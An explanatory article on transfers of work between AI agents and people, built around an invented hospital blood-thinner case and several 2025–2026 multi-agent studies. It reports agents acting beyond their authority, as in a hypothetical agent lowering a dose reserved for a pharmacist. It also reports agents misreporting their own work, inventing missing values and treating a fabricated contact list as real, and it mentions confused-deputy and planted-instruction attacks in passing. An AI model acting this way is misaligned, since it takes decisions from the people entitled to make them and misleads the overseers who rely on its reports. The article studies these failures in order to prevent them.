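# Handoffs between AI agents and people in safety-critical work: conflicts, deadlocks, timeouts and escalation

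## What is a handoff between agents, and when has it succeeded?

A handoff is the transfer of a task, the information it needs and the authority to act on it from one party to another. Nurses hand patients over at the end of a shift, air traffic controllers pass aircraft to the next controller, and flight instructors give the controls to a student and take them back. In software, the parties are increasingly AI agents. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal over several steps by planning, using a tool, reading the result and planning again. When several agents share a job, an orchestrator (a program or another agent) assigns the work and collects the results. People often keep the decisions that agents aren't allowed to make alone. A single job may involve many handoffs, and any of them can fail.

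*Tool: Handoff*, a guide for healthcare teams from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a standard method for transferring information "along with authority and responsibility". The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, defines a hand-off as a "transfer and acceptance" of responsibility for a patient's care. By that definition, a message that nobody takes up is not a handoff, however complete it is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, applies much the same idea to AI. It holds that delegation requires assigning authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome, as well as splitting a job into parts.

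In agent software, "handoff" can mean much less than this. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether groups of agents stay within their authorisation, a handoff is a single call to a transfer tool. The call carries the sender's last message, which should contain the current subtask, the necessary evidence, a summary of completed steps and the results from tools. This passes on information, but the designer has to settle separately whether the receiver is fit for the task and what it may now do.

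### A hospital example

In an invented case, a hospital moves a 71-year-old woman from intensive care to a general ward at 18:00. She takes nine medicines, including a blood thinner that is next due at 20:00. A compiling agent combines the medicines recorded in her intensive-care chart, her family doctor's records and the hospital pharmacy into one list. A dose-checking agent compares every dose on the list with her weight, her kidney function and the hospital's limits, and it may clear any dose within those limits. A dose outside them is an exception, which only the duty pharmacist, a person, may approve. The patient's kidneys are working badly this evening, so her usual dose of the blood thinner is above the limit.

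Medication errors are a known risk when patients move between wards. Relias Media's *JCAHO issues alert on meds at hand-off* reports a Joint Commission warning that failing to reconcile a patient's medicines during these moves can cause serious injury or death.

### The six steps, and how each one fails

When the dose-checking agent passes the blood thinner to the pharmacist, the handoff has six steps.

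| Step | What should happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The agent asks the duty pharmacist to decide on the dose | The request goes to a pharmacist whose shift has ended |
| Acceptance | The pharmacist agrees to take the decision, or declines | She never answers, and the agent treats silence as a yes |
| Transfer of information | The agent sends the dose, the limit, the kidney results and the time of the next dose | The kidney results are two days old |
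| Transfer of authority | Only the pharmacist may now change this entry in the chart | Both can change it, or neither can |
| Acknowledgement | The pharmacist confirms what she is deciding, and by when | The agent takes "message delivered" for a confirmation |
| Release | The agent stops work on the entry and records the transfer | The agent drops the task before the pharmacist has confirmed |

Real protocols merge these steps or change their order, since a receiver often needs the information before it can sensibly accept. In a cockpit, the handoff takes a few seconds. In AOPA's *Positive exchange of controls*, advice for student pilots from an American pilots' association, an instructor who wants to fly says "I have the controls", the student answers "You have the controls", and the instructor repeats the first sentence. They need to pass on very little information, because both pilots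 sit in front of the same instruments. The exchange makes clear who has authority to fly. Flying magazine warns of misunderstandings that leave both pilots trying to fly the aircraft, or neither.

Acceptance means little unless the receiver can refuse. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses "handoff" for the transfer of an aircraft's radar identification from one air traffic controller to another. Integrated Publishing's *Transfer Of Radar Identification*, a copy of a US Navy manual, gives the receiving controller a short list of replies, including "radar contact" and, for refusing, "unable".

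Agents may be poor at the second of those replies. Tomašev and colleagues argue that current models comply with almost any request that does not trip a safety rule, and that each agent in a long chain may pass a bad request on. This is a claim about how models behave after training, and they report no experiment testing it. A form with required fields helps either way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a booking agent that receives a plain-text travel request with no departure airport. The agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Given a form with the airport field empty, the agent stops and asks. The dose-checking agent should likewise ask when the patient's weight is missing, rather than fill in a typical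 one.

A handoff can fail because the receiver lacks information. The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017) describes a wounded soldier with a brain injury who arrived alone and confused at a rehabilitation unit, with a pain-relief pump and a urinary catheter. The admitting nurse did not know why he had either. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) creates a similar gap in an experiment with language models. A reviewer with the full record finds a problem, such as a missing approval. A second model call writes a handoff note, and a third must choose an action from that note without access to the full policy record. If the note doesn't mention the missing approval, the third call can't look it up.

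Poor information slows the work even when the result is still correct. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines coding agents that take over interrupted work. In one check, successors with notes or logs from their predecessor needed 43 to 59 percent fewer steps at the median than successors with only the code. Extra steps could matter when a dose is due at 20:00.

A message can pass on information, but it can't by itself grant authority. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second treats the request as legitimate. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes that receivers obtain their own authority for each task and never inherit the sender's. In the hospital, the dose-checking agent should not rely on the word "approved" in the compiling agent's note until it finds the pharmacist's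 approval in the record.

The last two steps belong together because, under AHRQ's rule, the sender stays responsible until the receiver has acknowledged that the handoff is understood and accepted. The guide calls this step particularly crucial when the handoff is electronic. AHRQ calls the technique a check-back: the sender gives the message, the receiver confirms its content, and the sender verifies that it arrived. The sender should release the task only after that. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a workspace for teams of coding agents, marks a released item as handed off in the sender's task file instead of deleting it, which leaves a record. A sender can also disappear without releasing anything. Reid and colleagues warn that when an operator shuts down a supervising agent, the sub-agents it started may keep running with nobody in charge of them.

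Some evidence from hospitals suggests that attention to these steps reduces errors and harm. Nine medical centres adopted I-PASS, a programme that structures what the sender reports and ends with a summary by the receiver. According to The Joint Commission, it cut preventable adverse events by 30 percent and medical errors by 23 percent across 10,740 admissions. I-PASS combines several measures, so these figures do not show how much any single step contributes. All the senders and receivers were also people, not AI agents.

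### When one of the parties is a person

The hospital example has handoffs in three directions. The compiling agent passes its list to the dose-checking agent, the dose-checking agent refers the blood thinner to the pharmacist, and the pharmacist passes her decision back to an agent that enters it in the chart.

A transfer between two AI agents can take seconds, the designer can make both use the same format, and a failed attempt is usually easy to repeat. The pharmacist, by contrast, may be at another bedside when the request arrives, and she can deal with only a handful of requests an hour. She also hasn't been following the case, so she has to understand it before she can decide anything.

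Research on situation awareness divides that picture into three levels, which Bishop, Stull and colleagues apply to handovers in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026). The receiver perceives the facts (the dose is above the limit), understands what they mean (failing kidneys clear the drug slowly, so it builds up) and projects what comes next (another dose at 20:00 would raise the risk of bleeding). The receiver also needs to know which facts the system's records support and which rest on somebody's memory, but a free-form summary mixes the two. Bishop and colleagues built a program that merges the records with the outgoing worker's report and tracks where each fact came from. On 13 test cases, its reports contained substantially less misinformation than a language model's direct summaries of the same material, and about as much useful content. They scored the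 reports, but nobody used one to take over a task, so the benefit to a reader is still unproven.

People also ask questions during a handoff. *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it*, a study of clinical handover, describes handover as two-way communication that builds an agreed understanding of the patient. The Joint Commission advises against hand-offs that rely on electronic or paper messages alone. An agent's request to a pharmacist is such a message, so the agent should at least be able to answer her questions about it.

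When a person hands work to an agent, the typical danger is that the instructions are too brief. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in experience or rank so wide that it impedes communication. The senior party assumes too much and leaves things out, and the junior party does not object. If the pharmacist types "reduce as usual", a colleague would know what she means or ask, but an agent may pick a reduction and carry on.

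### Conflict, deadlock, livelock, escalation and timeout

Five terms describe most of what can happen around these transfers, and the evening on the ward supplies an example of each.

A conflict arises when two parties take incompatible actions or give incompatible instructions. For example, the compiling agent copies "continue" for the blood thinner from the intensive-care chart, while the dose-checking agent puts the same medicine on hold. At 20:00 the nurse finds both instructions in the chart.

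In a deadlock, each party waits for something that another holds, so none can proceed. Suppose the dose-checking agent starts only once the list is final, and the compiling agent declares the list final only after the dose check. Both agents then wait, even though each one's rule looks sensible on its own.

In a livelock, the parties keep acting but the work makes no progress. For example, the dose-checking agent returns the list because the patient's weight is missing, the compiling agent finds no weight in its sources and sends the same list again, and the cycle repeats. The peer networks in *MasDrift* limit such loops by forcing a final answer after six handoffs. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a monitor that calls a person when an agent repeats an action too often, for instance by making the same call with the same parameters more than three times. The idea is plausible,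 but the prototype produced only 3 handoffs in 517 runs, too few to show that it works.

Escalation is a handoff in which an agent passes a decision to a person because it should not or cannot decide alone. The dose-checking agent escalates when it passes the decision about the blood thinner to the pharmacist. A fixed hospital rule requires this escalation, but in other cases the agent has to judge whether to ask.

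A timeout occurs when a set waiting time runs out without the expected response. The dose-checking agent sends its request at 19:00, allows twenty minutes, and has no answer by 19:20. The pharmacist may not have seen the request, or she may be halfway through her reply.

### Four conditions of success

A handoff has succeeded when the result is right, exactly one party at a time held the authority to act, the work arrived before its deadline, and somebody else can check a record of what happened. A system can complete its task and still fail to meet any one of these conditions.

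Suppose the pharmacist has not answered by 19:45, so the dose-checking agent lowers the dose itself and the nurse gives it at 20:00. It happens to be the dose the pharmacist would have chosen, and the patient comes to no harm. The handoff still failed, though a test based only on the dose would count it as a success. The agent made a decision that the hospital reserves for the pharmacist because agents will sometimes get such decisions wrong, and the same behaviour could lead to a wrong dose on another evening.

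The handoff also fails if the pharmacist correctly approves a lower dose at 20:40 but the nurse has already given the usual one. It can fail even if the pharmacist approves in time, if she does so by telephone and nobody writes it down. The patient gets the right dose that evening, but in the morning an agent finds an exception without a recorded approval and puts the medicine on hold again.

Even the first condition is harder to meet than one would think from an average score. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave models 739 synthetic tasks that another model had begun. Each task had between 8 and 17 yes-or-no requirements, such as keeping to a choice the user had already made or not repeating a completed update. GPT-5.4, working from structured notes, scored 92.8 out of 100 on average but met every requirement in only 52.1 percent of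 the tasks. A medicines list with eight of nine entries right would score 89 even if the wrong entry was the blood thinner.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* lists the entries a checker would want in a handoff record: who produced the work, which role receives it, the task, the evidence, the decisions so far and the items still open. These entries point to stored facts that later messages cannot change, so an investigator does not have to rely on the sender's account.

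### What makes the work safety-critical

Work is safety-critical when its failures can injure or kill people. Much of this harm is irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the properties that should determine how strictly to control a delegated task. For example, a person can delete a draft email but cannot recall one that has been sent. In a hospital, a brain bleed may cause damage that correcting the chart later cannot repair.

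Stopping may be dangerous too. Halting on an error is the cautious choice for most software, but an aircraft in flight cannot halt. *Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*, from a US Navy training manual, calls it critical that a pilot be at the controls at all times, including during the transfer. In medicine, the Joint Commission lists delayed treatment among the adverse events that inadequate hand-offs cause, along with wrong-site surgery and medication errors. While the agents wait for the pharmacist to answer, withholding the blood thinner may let the patient develop a clot, but allowing the usual dose may cause bleeding. The system therefore needs a safe default, an action that it takes by itself when no answer arrives in time. Doing nothing is not automatically the safe default, so someone with clinical authority has to choose the action in advance.

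## What gets lost when one agent passes work to another?

Unless it goes back to the original records, the dose-checking agent knows only what the compiling agent sends it. Suppose that at 18:30 it receives this note:

> The medicines list is complete, with nine items. The blood thinner continues at the usual dose and was last given at 08:00. Kidney function is somewhat reduced, so pharmacy may want to take a look. Please finish before the evening round.

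The note is short and clear, but acting on it could hurt the patient. It presents the pharmacist's mandatory approval as a suggestion. The chart is blank where a nurse should have recorded the 08:00 dose, so the compiling agent took the time from the schedule and stated it as fact. The kidney result has no value or date. The note names "pharmacy" rather than a person, so no one in particular has to act, and it says "the evening round" instead of giving a specific time.

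### Rules disappear more easily than facts

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, tested whether rules survive a handoff as well as facts do. They wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another, in areas such as scheduling, customer support and medical administration. Each conversation contains facts that the next agent needs and "boundary markers", phrases that limit the use of sensitive information (for example, "for the coordinator only"). A language model scored each marker 1 if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. The average over all markers is σ_b, the survival of rules, and the same average over the facts is σ_op. A summary that preserved one rule, paraphrased another, weakened a third and dropped a fourth would have a σ_b of about 0.53.

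Free-text summaries without a length limit scored about 0.80 for preserving rules (σ_b). A 25-word limit reduced that score to about 0.57, while the score for preserving facts (σ_op) stayed close to its maximum. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across individual handoffs, so a reader cannot assume that a summary with accurate facts also preserves the rules.

When a rule survived the handoff, its wording also mattered. If the rule was vague, such as "use discretion", the next agent revealed the sensitive information in 73 percent of cases with GPT-5-mini, 50 percent with DeepSeek-R1-32B and 38 percent with Qwen3-32B. With explicit rules, the rate fell below 15 percent for all three. The test covered only privacy rules, and the models are not the strongest available, so the percentages may not apply to a hospital's agents. But a dose limit, like a privacy rule, is a condition attached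 to a fact, and a summary can drop it in the same way.

Splitting up the work can make the loss much worse. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, cite a test on financial rules in which a single agent lost none of the policy facts, while a design with an orchestrator and subagents lost 85 percent. But handoffs aren't always the cause. In a control by Wang and colleagues, a single agent that had the whole conversation leaked more often than one that received a handoff with usable rules.

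A rule can also be passed on in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* describes several ways this happens. If a plan or deadline comes before the problem, a required stop can look like an adjustment to ongoing work. Repeated agreement can obscure an objection, and an approval from a similar past case can take the place of a current one. In "ownership deferral", the sender leaves an unresolved approval to whoever comes next, and a named person's duty becomes an optional check. "Pharmacy may want to take a look" is an example. Each agent that reads it can assume another will call the pharmacist.

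### Guesses become facts, and nobody asks

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have made the mistake easier to spot.

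Later agents often fail to correct such errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

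Sometimes the sender has the right information and does not pass it on. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that did not tell its supervisor agent which form of username a login required. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In one benchmark it covers, when a request lacked a required value, models tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it. A made-up weight of 70 kilograms would pass most automatic checks.

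### How common are these failures?

The usual baseline is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They collected execution traces, which are full logs of what the agents wrote and did, from seven multi-agent software frameworks. According to the conference summary of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they built the taxonomy by closely analysing 150 traces with help from expert annotators. It has fourteen failure modes in three groups. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled the larger collection, which has 1,642 traces in the paper's current version.

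In that version, the shares of the individual modes add up to 44.2 percent for system design, 32.3 percent for misalignment between agents and 23.5 percent for task verification. System design failures include repeating finished steps and not recognising when to stop. Misalignment covers most of the handoff problems above, including failure to ask for clarification (6.8 percent of all labels) and withheld information (less than 1 percent). Verification failures include stopping too early and checking the result badly.

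These are shares of failure labels, and one run can have several labels, so they don't mean that a third of runs failed through misalignment. The numbers have also changed between versions, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent from an earlier one. The order of the groups is the same in both, but the traces come from models and frameworks of 2025 or earlier, so the exact shares are a poor guide to a system built today.

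Later research focuses more on whether agents correct mistakes than on whether they make them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates. In these debates, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The agents failed to correct or recover from an error in 94.9 percent of the failed debates, and in 83.4 percent they had a problem with how they reached agreement, such as settling too early. Pitre and colleagues also had a model that did not know the outcomes label 500 successful debates, and 91.2 percent of those contained an error too. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but agents persisted with a wrong view of the problem in 60 percent of the failures and 8 percent of the successes.

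In a debate, every agent sees the original question, but the receiver of a handoff may see only the sender's version of it, which probably makes errors harder to correct. One result from debates still seems relevant to handoffs. Letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. So a dose-checking agent that can open the patient's chart is likely to be more useful than four more agents reading the same note.

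### What developers report

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the question using "issues", the problem reports that developers post on the code-sharing site GitHub. They selected 21 active open-source projects, each with at least 3,000 stars (a measure of popularity), ten contributors and 100 closed issues, and collected all 22,848 closed issues created before 16 November 2025. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and a manual review reduced them to 944. The researchers generally recorded only one problem per issue.

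The largest category, with 22.0 percent of the 944 issues, was orchestration and execution, which covers agents that run in the wrong order, loop, stop early or fail to pass on work. Coordination and handoff problems were the most common type within it, with 62 issues, or about 6.6 percent of the total. In one of them, a sub-agent could not transfer correctly back to the root agent. The category also includes competition for resources. One developer reported that a group of agents kept timing out because it was competing with active coding sessions.

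A further 14.7 percent concerned memory and state, including 42 cases of lost context. One developer complained that a team's shared context disappeared whenever the next agent took over. Such a bug can make even a perfect handoff note useless, because the software loses the information after the sender writes it.

These percentages are shares of reported issues, not failure rates. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of handoffs that agents attempted, which nobody knows for these projects. The 62 handoff issues might come from ten thousand attempts or a hundred million. Reports also favour failures that people notice. A crash produces an error message and often a complaint, but an agent that drops a dose limit without raising an error may leave nothing for a developer to report. The issues also include requests for new features, which made up 13.2 percent of the total. Two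 projects, Adk-python and Agno, supplied 268 of the 944 issues, so their bugs strongly affect the percentages.

Designers can use the issue study to see where to look for trouble, but a hospital would have to test its own handoffs to find out how often its agents will lose something.

### The structured handoff

The usual proposal for reducing these losses is the structured handoff. Reid and colleagues define it as a predefined format for everything one agent passes to another, so that a program can check whether a message is complete and follows the format. They count it among the most effective technical measures available, and quote GitHub engineers who blame failures on "missing structure, not model capability". This judgement comes from practice, and the experiments below support only part of it.

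Here is the compiling agent's note again, rewritten in six fields.

| Field | Free-text note | Structured handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Please finish" | Check nine doses against the patient's weight, her kidney function and the hospital's limits |
| Constraints | "Pharmacy may want to take a look" | Any dose above the limit requires the duty pharmacist's approval before a nurse gives it |
| Evidence | "Kidney function is somewhat reduced" | Kidney result from 16:10 today, with its value and a link to the laboratory record |
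| Unknowns | "Last given at 08:00" | The chart has no entry for the 08:00 dose of the blood thinner. The compiling agent has asked the intensive-care nurse and will pass on her answer |
| Permissions | Nothing | The dose-checking agent may clear doses within the limits and put others on hold. It may not change a dose |
| Deadline | "Before the evening round" | The blood thinner is due at 20:00. Any request must reach the pharmacist by 19:00 |

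The goal covers the whole task, so the receiver can notice when a step no longer serves it. Constraints should keep the rule's original wording, because paraphrasing can weaken it. The evidence field links to the record, so the receiver can check the kidney result instead of relying on the word "somewhat".

The unknowns field may be the most useful of the six, because it lets the compiling agent report that the 08:00 entry is missing and name who will resolve it. Without that field, the agent would have to leave the entry out or fill the gap itself. The permissions field prevents misunderstandings, but the hospital's software still has to enforce the limits. The deadline is a clock time with a reason, so the receiver can see what depends on it. A pharmacist called to decide about the blood thinner would need a different message, built around that decision.

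The format also needs a way to show that work has paused. A2A, an open protocol for communication between agents, gives each task a state, such as "working", "completed" or "input required". The last of these means that the agent cannot continue until it receives something more. The dose-checking agent could use it while waiting for the pharmacist, so that the orchestrator doesn't mistake a waiting task for a finished or broken one. The label doesn't show who must answer, by when, or what happens if nobody does, so the handoff itself has to include those details.

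### Does structure help?

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to stop sensitive information from leaking: telling the model to respect the rules, deleting the sensitive phrases with a program, and adding a field that lists who may receive each piece of information. Only the list prevented every leak, in 48 cases on each of their two main models, but they had filled it in from the known correct answers. When they put wrong entries in the same field, the information leaked in 44 of 48 cases, the same as with no rule. Chen and colleagues add that a typed format by itself did not reliably beat free text in this study.

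Chen and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of handoffs written as free text, structured data or a checkable list, with hypotheses fixed in advance. An orchestrator read a request containing mandatory requirements, two worker agents each proposed part of the solution, and a merging agent made the final decision. The checkable list quoted each requirement exactly from the request and paired it with a condition that a program could test. The program checked the final decision against every condition and caught 78.7 percent of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same material caught 59.0 percent. These figures are for Qwen3-8B, a small model.

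The list helped most clearly when somebody tampered with the messages. Without tampering, two other small models made more unsafe decisions with the list than with ordinary structured data (11.1 versus 2.8 percent for one, and 16.7 versus 8.3 percent for the other). Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. They traced Qwen3-8B's remaining unsafe decisions to errors in the model's list of requirements, because those decisions disappeared when they replaced the list with a correct one.

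Both experiments suggest that the benefit comes more from correct content and a program that enforces it than from the format. Both used artificial tasks, and neither involved a clinical handoff.

A strict format can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of one multi-agent system running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of three test sets, more than half of the errors occurred because the model did not produce the required format, which left the system without a final answer. Albayaydh and colleagues report that in one tool-use category, models in a dedicated structured mode made the wrong number of calls far more often than models working from ordinary prompts. Stronger models probably make fewer formatting errors, but a safety-critical system still needs a plan for messages its software can't read.

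### What a fixed format leaves out

The main objection to structured handoffs is that someone has to choose the fields before knowing the case. Suppose the patient told a nurse at 17:30 that her nose had been bleeding all afternoon. This could matter more to the decision about a blood thinner than anything in the handoff, but none of the six fields covers it. A free-text note might have included it. The structured message would look complete without it, and a program would accept the message.

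The objection is correct, and adding more fields only partly answers it. A designer who adds a field for bleeding will still miss the next unexpected symptom, and long forms encourage agents to fill gaps with plausible values. It is better to keep structured fields for rules that must survive the handoff, add a field for free remarks and give the receiver access to the original record. Going back to the source has some support, as Chen and colleagues note that in MasDrift, the benchmark on staying within authorisation, reminding agents of the original request at each call reduced unauthorised actions.

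Stricter completeness checks are another option, but they can also block legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues tested checks that compared the list of requirements with the original request before any agent could act on the list. The checks blocked every unsafe decision that resulted from a planted instruction, although the researchers had derived some of the rules from the same attack templates. The checks also refused between 11.1 and 45.8 percent of legitimate requests, depending on the model. In a hospital, the duty pharmacist would have to handle many of those refusals.

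## Why do agents working in parallel produce conflicts?

Agents working in parallel produce conflicts because each plans its changes from a record that another may already be changing. When one agent starts after another has finished, the record at least doesn't change while it works. Parallel agents can conflict over a resource, over what something means, or over who has authority, and a remedy for one kind of conflict often doesn't help with another.

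A conflict over a resource arises when two agents change the same thing. Suppose the compiling agent and the dose-checking agent both open the chart entry for the blood thinner at 18:40. The compiling agent adds the time of the last dose and saves. The dose-checking agent, still working from its earlier copy, adds a hold and saves. If the software overwrites the whole entry with each save, the second save erases the time of the last dose.

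In a conflict over meaning, the changes fit together but rest on different assumptions. The compiling agent might start listing each medicine by its total daily dose while the dose-checking agent still reads every number as a single dose. The agents edit different fields, so the software reports no problem, but the dose-checking agent reads a medicine taken twice a day as having double its real dose.

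A conflict over authority arises when two sources give opposite orders and both seem entitled to give them. For example, a doctor may tell a nurse to give a blood thinner that a dose-checking agent has put on hold.

Programmers have studied the first two kinds for decades, because they constantly combine changes that different people made to one program. According to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), this research distinguishes textual, syntactic, build and semantic interference. Textual interference is a conflict over a resource, in which two people have changed the same lines. Semantic interference is a conflict over meaning, in which the combined program runs but does the wrong thing. Most experiments with parallel agents also use programming, because a computer can test the combined result.

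### Two agents on one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how often two coding agents succeed when they change the same program at the same time. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, the two agents receive different features to add. Each agent works in its own copy of the program, sees only its own feature's description and can take up to 100 actions. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's copies.

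The researchers showed that the features in a task are compatible by writing, for every pool of features, one solution that contains them all and passes all their tests. But the features touch the same code, and in 77.3 percent of tasks the separately written reference solutions conflict with each other.

When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes into one version. If the ordinary merge fails, the program tries keeping both sides' changes, and if that fails too, it uses a small language model trained to resolve trivial clashes such as different indentation. The merged version must pass the tests for both features, so an agent that does its own part correctly still fails if its partner's part breaks or the two parts don't work together. For comparison, a single agent implements both features alone.

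| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 tasks (48%) | 183 tasks (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two strongest models succeeded about 25 percent of the time in pairs, roughly half the single-agent rate. The ratio calculated from the counts is slightly higher, at 55 to 58 percent. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Agents may have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks, and a single agent often fails the hardest tasks too.

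In a smaller test on 46 tasks from three task sets, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. The two-agent rate is more than double the main result, probably because these tasks happened to be much easier than the benchmark as a whole. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than the success rates themselves.

Some of that fall could reflect the larger amount of work. If each extra agent added a feature, and features succeeded or failed independently, a success rate of 68.6 percent for two features would imply about 83 percent for each. Three features would then succeed together 57 percent of the time, and four 47 percent. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination itself gets harder with more agents, but each rate has a wide confidence interval because there were only 46 tasks.

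### Why messages helped so little

The agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts. With only the ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4 percent of tasks when they could send messages and in 13.9 percent when they couldn't. After the program applied its other two merging steps, the success rate was 27.9 percent in both cases, so a merging tool could have repaired much of the overlap that the messages prevented.

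Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing where to edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing what the edits should do). In one of their cases, two agents had to change a function that groups a list, for instance customers by city. One had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different values, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would change. The first option should have been off by default, but the second agent reported it as on, and neither noticed. One sentence confirming the default would have prevented the failure.

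The instructions may have encouraged this. The prompt told the agents that they must prevent merge conflicts and should share exact line ranges early. It didn't ask them to agree on default values or how the features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues revised the prompt repeatedly and report only marginal improvements, but their revisions mainly targeted overlapping edits.

Early planning had the clearest association with fewer conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4 percent of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. The difference was significant in seven of eight difficulty groups, so easier tasks don't explain it. Agents also mentioned more line numbers in runs without conflicts, an average of 32.6 compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to plan first, and the figures cover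 only merge conflicts, so they don't show that a plan would make the finished program work.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42 percent, an agent had clearly described its work and its partner proceeded as if that work didn't exist. They call this a failure of expectation.
- In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised, a failure of commitment. One agent announced that it had added two parameters, and the merged code contained only one.
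- In 26 percent, communication itself broke down, for example because nobody answered a direct question.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange of the first type. An agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would create a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section. The partner had the information it needed but did not act on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on 50 runs and a good deal of interpretation, but missing messages account for only about a quarter of the failures.

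Because each agent worked in its own copy of the code, it could not easily tell when its partner had broken a promise. An agent told that "the handler is at line 50" could not open its partner's copy to check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange information a partner can check, such as the exact first line of a shared function.

### Is the comparison fair?

The single agent has an advantage because, according to CooperBench's documentation, it has perfect information about both features, while each agent in a pair starts with half. In many organisations nobody knows all the requirements, so giving them all to a single agent isn't a realistic alternative.

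The score also doesn't account for time, and two agents might finish in half the time of one. But a fast result that fails its tests still needs repair, so a fair comparison would count the time until the program works, which CooperBench doesn't measure.

The tasks are also small, averaging 52 changed lines per feature. One agent can easily keep track of two such features, so a second agent adds little. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have separate roles, found that teams helped when single agents struggled but hurt when single agents already did well. Working together may therefore be more useful on tasks too large for one agent.

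The version of CooperBench presented at a conference in October 2026 tests another possible explanation, that splitting work is difficult for anyone. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could implement the features alone, the best models working together failed on about half of the pairs of features, so a lack of programming skill can't be the whole explanation.

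### Do newer models do better?

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models on their benchmark, ParallACT, which has two types of task. In a contradictory task, both requests require changes to the same code, and combining two separate solutions fails, although a joint solution exists. In a complementary task, the two parts must agree on a shared interface. They fail to agree if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list but the other agent's code expects a dictionary.

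These are the shares of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two in parallel, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two in parallel, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
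| Two in parallel, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% |

The open-weight models showed the same pattern, falling on average from 60 to 19 percent on contradictory tasks. So the problem persisted in a newer generation of models, although the tasks differ from CooperBench's and the percentages aren't comparable.

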